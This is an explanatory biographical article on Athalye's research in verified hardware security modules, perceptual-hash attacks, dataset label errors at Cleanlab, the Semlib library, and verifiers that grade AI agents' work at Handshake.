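The chip reaches the same state $s_f$ after $n$ clock cycles, whatever state $s$ the last application left behind. The next application can't learn anything from the last one, since it would find the chip in the same state if the last one had never run.

To prove this, the team used a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, to look for two starting states that would still differ after the cleaning program had run. They first ran it with no cleaning program, and it found leftover data in the registers, the instruction decoder and the input and output circuits. They added instructions to clear that data and tried again. After they cleared the registers, some data remained in the circuitry that writes to memory, and a dummy write removed it. The finished program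 has 58 instructions and takes 180,342 cycles, or 3.6 milliseconds.

Switching applications took 134 milliseconds, fast enough for a person pressing buttons. Sending a 40-kilobyte application over a slow serial connection took 127 of those milliseconds. Athalye and colleagues estimated that the two extra chips would add about $8 to the price of a wallet.

The proof covers only the application chip. The team did not verify the USB chip and assumed the 870-line kernel was correct. Their prototype was a set of development boards with no protection against physical tampering. The design also relies on people to read the display before they press the button.

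### Knox: defining a leak

Deterministic start stops one application from passing secrets to the next, but an application could still leak its own key to the outside world. Ruling that out requires a definition of a leak. A common one, noninterference, requires that secrets have no effect on what an outsider can see. An HSM can't meet that requirement, because a signature has to depend on the signing key. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) instead proposes information-preserving refinement (IPR), which requires a device to behave as specified and reveal nothing beyond what its specification allows. The paper also introduces Knox, a framework for proving that a device satisfies IPR.

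The thesis explains the definition with a device that stores a backup key behind a four-digit PIN. The device's specification is a 17-line program that returns the key if someone enters the right PIN. It returns the same error whether the PIN is wrong or there have already been ten wrong guesses in a row. The specification describes only the answers, not how long they take.

IPR compares two situations:

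- In the real world, there is an actual device with wires. A small program called the driver translates a request such as "retrieve the key with PIN 1234" into signals on those wires, and translates the reply back. An honest computer uses the driver. An attacker who controls the computer can bypass it and send any signals at all, one clock cycle at a time.
- In the ideal world, there is only the specification. An honest computer sends its requests straight to it. The attacker still expects wires, so another program, the emulator, has to imitate them. The emulator can send requests to the specification and use the answers, but it has no access to the stored PIN or key.

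The device $M_i$ satisfies IPR for the specification $M_s$ and the driver $d$ if there is some emulator $e$ that makes the two worlds indistinguishable:

$$M_i \approx_{\mathrm{IPR}[d]} M_s \;:=\; \exists e,\;\; \mathrm{real}(M_i, d) \approx \mathrm{ideal}(M_s, e).$$

In the ideal world, the attacker can't learn more than the specification's answers, because the emulator has no access to anything else. If the real device produces exactly the same signals, it doesn't reveal anything more either. Athalye adapted this idea from cryptography, where researchers use a similar test to show that a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that a statement is true.

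Suppose the stored PIN is 1337 and the device compares it with each guess using `strcmp`, a standard C function that stops at the first mismatch. The guess 0000 fails on the first digit and 1234 fails on the second, so the error for 1234 arrives slightly later. The emulator gets the same error from the specification in both cases, so it cannot reproduce both delays, and the device does not satisfy IPR.

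Even this small leak would help a thief. Normally, a thief with ten guesses has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a random four-digit PIN. If the delay shows how many leading digits are right, the thief can work out the PIN one digit at a time, and ten guesses are enough for 715 of the 10,000 possible PINs, or about 7 percent.

The solution is to make every comparison take the same number of cycles. The emulator can then request an answer from the specification, wait for that number of cycles and send the error.

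IPR also rules out leaks unrelated to timing. A device that gave different error messages for a wrong PIN and for too many guesses would fail, because the specification gives the same error for both. A device that replied before saving the number of wrong guesses would also fail, because an attacker could cut the power after each reply and never reach the limit. A similar mistake affected the iPhone 5s.

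Athalye and colleagues used Knox to verify three simple HSMs. One generates one-time login codes and consists of 2,950 lines of Verilog (a language for describing circuits) and 360 lines of C and assembly code. Its specification is only 10 lines long, not counting the definition of the standard algorithm for the codes. Knox compared the specification directly with the circuit. When the device used public-key cryptography, this comparison was too difficult for the solver because the mathematical definition of a signature looks nothing like optimized code running on a processor.

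### Parfait: a proof in stages

Parfait, the last of the three systems, divides that comparison into smaller ones. In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (2024), Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues proved that IPR is transitive:

$$M_1 \approx_{\mathrm{IPR}[d_{12}]} M_2 \;\text{ and }\; M_2 \approx_{\mathrm{IPR}[d_{23}]} M_3 \;\Longrightarrow\; M_1 \approx_{\mathrm{IPR}[d_{12}\circ d_{23}]} M_3.$$

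Parfait uses five versions of each device: the specification, a program in a language designed for proofs, that program in C, its assembly code, and the complete circuit with the program stored inside it. If the circuit reveals no more than the assembly code, and the assembly code reveals no more than the specification, then the circuit reveals no more than the specification.

The developer proves that the program matches the specification. The team could reuse cryptographic code and proofs from HACL★, an existing library. Two existing compilers then translate the program into C and assembly code, and the proof relies on their correctness. None of these versions includes timing, since each treats a whole command as a single step, however long it takes.

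Parfait first accounts for timing at the circuit level, where it simulates the circuit cycle by cycle. It uses symbols in place of particular values, so one simulation covers all of them. Computing a signature takes tens of millions of cycles, and the formulas the simulation produces would otherwise soon become too large for the solver. Parfait therefore stops regularly to check that the circuit and the assembly code have computed the same values, then replaces the long formulas with new symbols and continues.

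Parfait's emulator runs a second copy of the circuit with dummy data instead of the real secrets. Just before the device saves the result of a command, the emulator gets the correct answer from the specification and inserts it into the copy. If a secret affected the timing, the copy and the real circuit would no longer match and the proof would fail. This also catches delays that a compiler introduced, even if the compiler translated the program correctly.

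Other researchers had mostly relied on assumptions about which operations leak. HACL★, for example, assumes that multiplication always takes the same time, which is false on the Cortex-M3. Parfait doesn't need this assumption because it checks the program on the circuit that will run it. But each proof applies to only one program on one circuit, so changing either means running the check again.

The team built two applications and verified each on two processors. One signs certificates with ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm. It has commands to set the keys and sign a message, but none to read a key. The other hashes passwords with a secret key, so someone who steals a password database can't test guesses without the device.

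| Application | Processor | Specification (lines) | Software (lines) | Hardware (lines of Verilog) | Time to check the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate signing | Ibex | 40 | 2,300 | 13,500 | 80 hours |
| Certificate signing | PicoRV32 | 40 | 2,300 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| Password hashing | Ibex | 30 | 1,000 | 13,500 | 6 minutes |
| Password hashing | PicoRV32 | 30 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 minutes |

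Although the PicoRV32 is simpler, it took longer to check because it needs more cycles to run the same program.

Besides the 40 lines, a reviewer would have to read HACL★'s definitions of the cryptographic algorithms, which those lines use, and the driver, which is about 100 lines and must also be correct. This is still far less than the nearly 16,000 lines of software and hardware in the signing device with the Ibex processor.

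Moving from the Ibex to the PicoRV32 took two hours and 10 new lines of proof. The password application and its proof also took two hours. Parfait's developers did this work themselves, using the same cryptographic library and most of the same hardware design. Someone new to the system would presumably need longer.

The verified device is slower than commercial devices. With the Ibex processor at 100 megahertz, it made 1.1 signatures per second, compared with 12.5 for the Nitrokey HSM 2 and 13.7 for the YubiHSM 2. The comparison is rough because the devices have different processors and software. Much of the difference seems to come from CompCert, the verified compiler that produces the assembly code. When GCC, a standard compiler, compiled the code instead, the same device made 8.1 signatures per second, but the proof does not cover that version.

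Athalye and colleagues verified only simple processors, of the kind found in many HSMs. They expect that verifying faster processors, which execute instructions out of order, will require new ideas. Before verifying the Ibex, they removed one kind of reset and replaced its multiplier with a simpler one.

Parfait assumes that the attacker can control and observe the device's wires but nothing else. It therefore doesn't protect against someone who measures the chip's power consumption, temperature or electromagnetic radiation. It also can't detect a mistake in the specification. If those 40 lines included a command to return the signing key, a device that returned it would pass verification.

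The proof also has gaps, because a computer does not check all of it. The team used the proof assistant Coq for the theory of IPR, F★ for the software and Rosette for the hardware, and Athalye and colleagues argue only on paper that the three fit together. The proof that the compiler from F★ to C is correct is also on paper, and only partial. Athalye acknowledges that a single tool could close such gaps but says that this usually takes considerable effort. Even with these gaps, Parfait provides much stronger evidence than testing.

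### Image hashes and teaching

In 2021 Athalye also examined two systems that technology companies had developed to find known images of child sexual abuse. Both use perceptual hashes, short codes that are similar for similar images. A company can compare the code of a user's picture with a list of codes for illegal images.

Apple planned to use its NeuralHash system on photographs that people stored in iCloud, and estimated the chance of flagging an account by accident at one in a trillion. In August 2021, someone using the name Asuhariet Ygvar worked out the algorithm from Apple's software, and Cory Cornelius used it to produce two different images with the same code, according to Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*. Athalye (2021) released *NeuralHash Collider*, a demonstration program that could make an image match a chosen code.

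Apple responded to the collisions in general, not to Athalye's program. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reported Apple's statement that people had analyzed a generic version, not the final one. Apple added that a second, secret algorithm and human reviewers would check an account after 30 matches. The deliberate collisions showed that a match did not prove someone had an illegal image, but they did not disprove Apple's one-in-a-trillion figure, which was about accidental errors. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Another researcher, Nicholas Weaver, thought attackers could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers.

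Microsoft's system, PhotoDNA, is older and more widely used. Microsoft said that its codes could not be used to recreate an image. Athalye's *Inverting PhotoDNA*, published in December 2021, showed that the codes retained enough information to produce a thumbnail-quality copy, with rough body shapes and faces. He chose most of his examples for their quality, but he also published five random ones and noted that the results were not always perfect. The copies were enough to contradict Microsoft's claim, although he could not recover the original pictures exactly.

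Microsoft does not appear to have replied to Athalye publicly. In 2026, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel described several weaknesses in the algorithm in their paper *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*. According to CyberInsider, they too recovered recognizable shapes from the codes, and Microsoft confirmed that at least some of their attacks worked on the version in use.

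Athalye and two colleagues also teach *The Missing Semester of Your CS Education* (2026), a short MIT course on practical tools such as the command line and version control. They first taught it in 2019, and the latest edition, in January 2026, included a class on programming with AI agents.

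## Cleanlab and Handshake, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, while still working on his doctorate, Athalye founded Cleanlab with Curtis Northcutt and Jonas Mueller, two friends from MIT. Northcutt became chief executive, Mueller chief scientist and Athalye chief technology officer. The company began with software for finding label errors, which are wrong categories recorded for items in a dataset.

That March, the three also published a study of such errors, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). It examined the test sets of ten datasets that researchers use to compare models. A test set is the part of a dataset reserved for measuring accuracy. If a label there is wrong, a model is marked wrong for the right answer and correct for repeating the mistake.

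### Label errors in ten test sets

Checking every item by hand would have cost too much, so the team used a program to flag suspicious ones. Five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then looked at each flagged item. They could choose the given label, the label the program suggested, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the given label. For the two largest datasets, the team checked a random sample of the flagged items and extrapolated.

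| Dataset | Contents | Items | Flagged | Confirmed as errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
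| QuickDraw | sketches | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 10.12% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 10.0 million | 533,249 | 732 of 1,000 checked | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 20,371 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The average error rate is 3.3 percent. The ImageNet figures are for its validation set, because the test labels are not public. Caltech-256, QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews have no separate test set, so the team examined the full datasets.

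The program was much less precise on some datasets than on others. Workers confirmed 82 of the 93 items it flagged in 20news but only 54 of the 275 in CIFAR-10. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors this method finds in CIFAR-10 do not match the ones people recognize.

The 2,916 ImageNet errors also include several kinds of problem. Most workers agreed on the suggested replacement for only 1,428 of them. For 597, most workers thought both the original label and the replacement applied, as they might for a photograph of two objects. Most rejected both labels for 293, and there was no majority on the remaining 598.

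The program also missed errors. Experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, spending about 67 seconds on each, while the Mechanical Turk workers had spent five. They found label problems in 41 percent of the flagged images and 16 percent of the unflagged ones. Since the program had left 89 percent of ImageNet unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate for the whole set from 6 percent to nearly 20 percent. More than half of the problems in the unflagged images were photographs that fit two labels, and only 3.2 percent of the unflagged images had one clearly better label.

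Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of 34 published models on ImageNet as a whole, but it changed the ranking greatly on the 1,428 images with an agreed replacement label. On those images, NASNet-large fell from first by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The paper suggests that large models had learned the labelers' systematic mistakes along with the real categories.

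The choice of images may also explain part of this reversal. The team used a ResNet-50 to suggest the replacement labels, so the subset contains only images on which that network's suggestion was right. This gives an advantage to similar networks such as ResNet-18, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

The paper also estimates what would happen in a dataset with more errors. If a model's accuracy is $A_C$ on the corrected images and $A_B$ on the others, and the corrected images make up a share $N$ of the test set, its expected accuracy is

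$$A(N) = N A_C + (1-N) A_B.$$

In ImageNet, $N$ is only 2.9 percent, so $A_B$ largely determines the ranking. The team raised $N$ by removing correctly labeled images at random, and ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 when $N$ reached about 9 percent. The title's claim that label errors "destabilize" benchmarks therefore applies to datasets with more errors than the ImageNet set they tested.

### How confident learning works

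The program that flagged the items uses confident learning, which Northcutt developed during his own PhD at MIT. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the method, and Athalye is not an author. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on part of the dataset and use it to predict the labels of the rest. Repeat with different parts until every item has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. Otherwise the model could simply memorize a wrong label.
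2. For each class $j$, take all the items with that label and average the probability the model gives to $j$. This average, $t_j$, is the threshold for the class.
3. For each item, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, choose the most probable. If there are none, leave the item out of the count.
4. Count the items in a table of given labels against likely labels. Items whose two labels differ are suspected errors.

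Suppose a dataset has six pictures, three labeled "dog" and three labeled "cat":

| Picture | Given label | Probability of dog | Probability of cat | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 0.98 | 0.02 | dog |
| 2 | dog | 0.92 | 0.08 | dog |
| 3 | dog | 0.80 | 0.20 | none |
| 4 | cat | 0.16 | 0.84 | cat |
| 5 | cat | 0.52 | 0.48 | cat |
| 6 | cat | 0.94 | 0.06 | dog |

The thresholds are

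$$t_{dog} = \frac{0.98+0.92+0.80}{3} = 0.90, \qquad t_{cat} = \frac{0.84+0.48+0.06}{3} = 0.46.$$

Picture 6 reaches the dog threshold but not the cat threshold, so the method flags it. Picture 5 shows why each class needs its own threshold. The model gives "dog" a probability of 0.52 and "cat" 0.48, so a simpler method that used only the most probable class would flag the picture. But 0.52 is far below the probability this model usually gives to dogs, while 0.48 is enough to reach the cat threshold.

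The resulting table has two dogs labeled "dog", two cats labeled "cat" and one dog labeled "cat". Picture 3 reached neither threshold, so the method scales the "dog" row up from two items to three. It then estimates that one label in six is wrong. In the test-set study, the team used this kind of estimate to decide how many items to flag. They flagged the items where another class's probability exceeded the given label's by the most. In this example, that would again be picture 6.

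Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones if two conditions hold. Errors in the model's probabilities must stay within certain limits, and the chance of a wrong label must depend only on an item's true class, not on the particular picture. Real photographs do not always meet these conditions. In the test-set study, the program wrongly flagged a close-up of part of a sewing machine and a picture of an airplane taken from inside its cockpit.

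### The company and its products

Northcutt became interested in label errors when he built a system to detect cheating in MIT and Harvard's online courses, as he recounts in *The History, Present, and Future*. The records of who had cheated were too unreliable to train a model on. He released the first version of the open-source library, also called cleanlab, in 2017, four years before the company existed. He also used the method at Amazon and Google to clean recordings for training voice assistants.

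In his history of the company, he praises Athalye's programming, teaching and ICML award but does not credit him with any part of the method. Athalye's clearest contribution to this research is the test-set study, on which he is the second author. Jessy Lin, another member of labsix, helped with the early stages of the study.

Cleanlab gave the library away and sold Cleanlab Studio, which let companies correct their data without programming. Goodwin (2023), a law firm that worked on Menlo Ventures' investment in Cleanlab, described this combination of free and paid software in October of that year. Cleanlab announced $30 million in funding along with its Trustworthy Language Model, which scores how far a customer can trust a language model's answers. Besides Menlo Ventures, its investors included Bain Capital Ventures, TQ Ventures and Databricks Ventures.

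The company thus shifted its focus from the data that goes into a model to the model's answers. Cleanlab later described its main business as making AI agents reliable by detecting poor answers, finding their causes and blocking unsafe answers. The founders also taught *Introduction to Data-Centric AI*, a short MIT course on improving datasets instead of models.

### Semlib

On September 11, 2025, Athalye released Semlib, a Python library he wrote to process his team's performance reviews. Team members had reviewed themselves and their colleagues, and he had to collect the comments about each person. Athalye explains in *Semlib* that he first gave all the documents to Claude Sonnet 4 at once. The model mixed up self-reviews with comments from others and sometimes assigned feedback to the wrong person.

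He then divided the task into smaller requests. For a team of $n$ people, the program makes $n(n-1)$ requests, each to extract what one person wrote about another, and $n$ more, each to summarize the comments about one person. A team of ten needs 100 requests. Athalye had also done the task by hand, and he judged the program's summaries better than his own. His judgment covers one set of private documents, so it is weak evidence of how well the approach works elsewhere.

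Semlib provides standard programming operations, such as filtering, sorting and combining lists, but the programmer describes the criterion in ordinary language. For example, a program could sort research papers by relevance to someone's interests. Many requests can run at the same time, and simple ones can go to cheaper models. A programmer can also leave arithmetic to ordinary code. Research systems such as LOTUS and DocETL already offered similar operations, but Athalye describes Semlib as much simpler.

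He concluded that giving a model a large amount of text and "hoping for the best doesn't work", and that even reasoning models and agents often failed at complex data processing. He expected agents to improve but thought programmers would need to divide up difficult tasks until artificial general intelligence arrived. His test used a model from 2025, so it does not show whether the best agents of late 2026 still need tasks divided for them.

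### The sale to Handshake

Handshake, a job platform for students and recent graduates, acquired Cleanlab on January 28, 2026. Sacra's *Handshake acqui-hires Cleanlab for data quality* describes the deal as made largely to hire the staff. Nine employees, including the three founders, joined Handshake's research organization. Datasite (2026), which tracks mergers, reports that the companies did not disclose the terms.

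Handshake had begun selling AI companies the work of experts who write and check training data. In his announcement, *Letter from the CEO*, Northcutt (2026) said that competing data companies were already finding their experts through Handshake's network. Handshake had the experts but needed a research group, which Cleanlab could provide. He promised to keep the cleanlab library open source, under a more permissive license.

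Handshake's AI business grew quickly, and in August 2026 the company's chief executive, Garrett Lord, put its AI revenue at about $1 billion a year, 虎嗅网 reported in *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026). Handshake pays 60 to 70 percent of this to the experts, which leaves about $300 million.

### Grading the work of AI agents

Athalye's research at Handshake is about judging whether an AI agent has done a job properly. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks typical of a junior investment banker's work, such as building a financial model in Excel. Each task took bankers five hours on average. All three Cleanlab founders are among the paper's 28 authors.

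Bankers wrote a rubric of about 150 weighted pass-or-fail criteria for each task. The best model tested, GPT-5.4, failed nearly half of the criteria, and bankers considered none of its work ready to send to a client. These results are from April 2026, before the release of several stronger models.

The benchmark has too many criteria to check by hand each time, so it relies on a verifier, a program that grades the work. Developers can also use its grades as rewards in training. Lau and colleagues tried this with a small model, Qwen 3 4B, and raised its score from 1 to 13 percent on 20 tasks held out of training. A wrong grade does the same kind of harm as a label error, because it rewards the model for bad work or penalizes it for good work. Athalye also co-wrote a paper on learning from such imperfect rewards, *An imperfect verifier is good enough* (2026), with Andreas Plesner and Francisco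 Guzmán.

Athalye is the last of seven authors on a November 2026 paper about the verifier, Gandalf. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Gandalf as an AI agent that chooses which files to open and which calculations to run. It works on a copy of the files and cannot alter the original work. Other verifiers follow fixed steps, or read only a text version of the files or a record of what the first agent did.

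To compare them, two bankers independently graded 2,464 criteria from 24 tasks, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The work met 66.3 percent of the criteria, so a verifier that passed everything would be right about two times in three and never find a fault. Dücker and colleagues therefore used a score, $F_1$, that depends on how well the verifier finds unmet criteria:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

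Here $R$ is the share of unmet criteria that the verifier caught, and $P$ is the share of its "unmet" verdicts that were right. With the model Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf scored 0.864 and its closest competitor, Archipelago, scored 0.852. Gandalf cost $9.81 for the full set of tasks, and Archipelago cost $46.73. With GPT-5.4 the gap in scores was larger, 0.892 to 0.765.

The experiments do not show which features of Gandalf account for this. Removing its written guidance on banking conventions or its access to market-data tools did not measurably change the score. The team suggests that this is because the agents had already saved most of the necessary data in their files and many criteria stated the expected answer. The team did not test whether Gandalf's more accurate grades produce better-trained agents.

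Athalye's affiliation on the November paper is Handshake AI Research. His published comments on AI since 2021 are mostly about its reliability at particular tasks, and he does not appear to have commented publicly on catastrophic risk or AI regulation.
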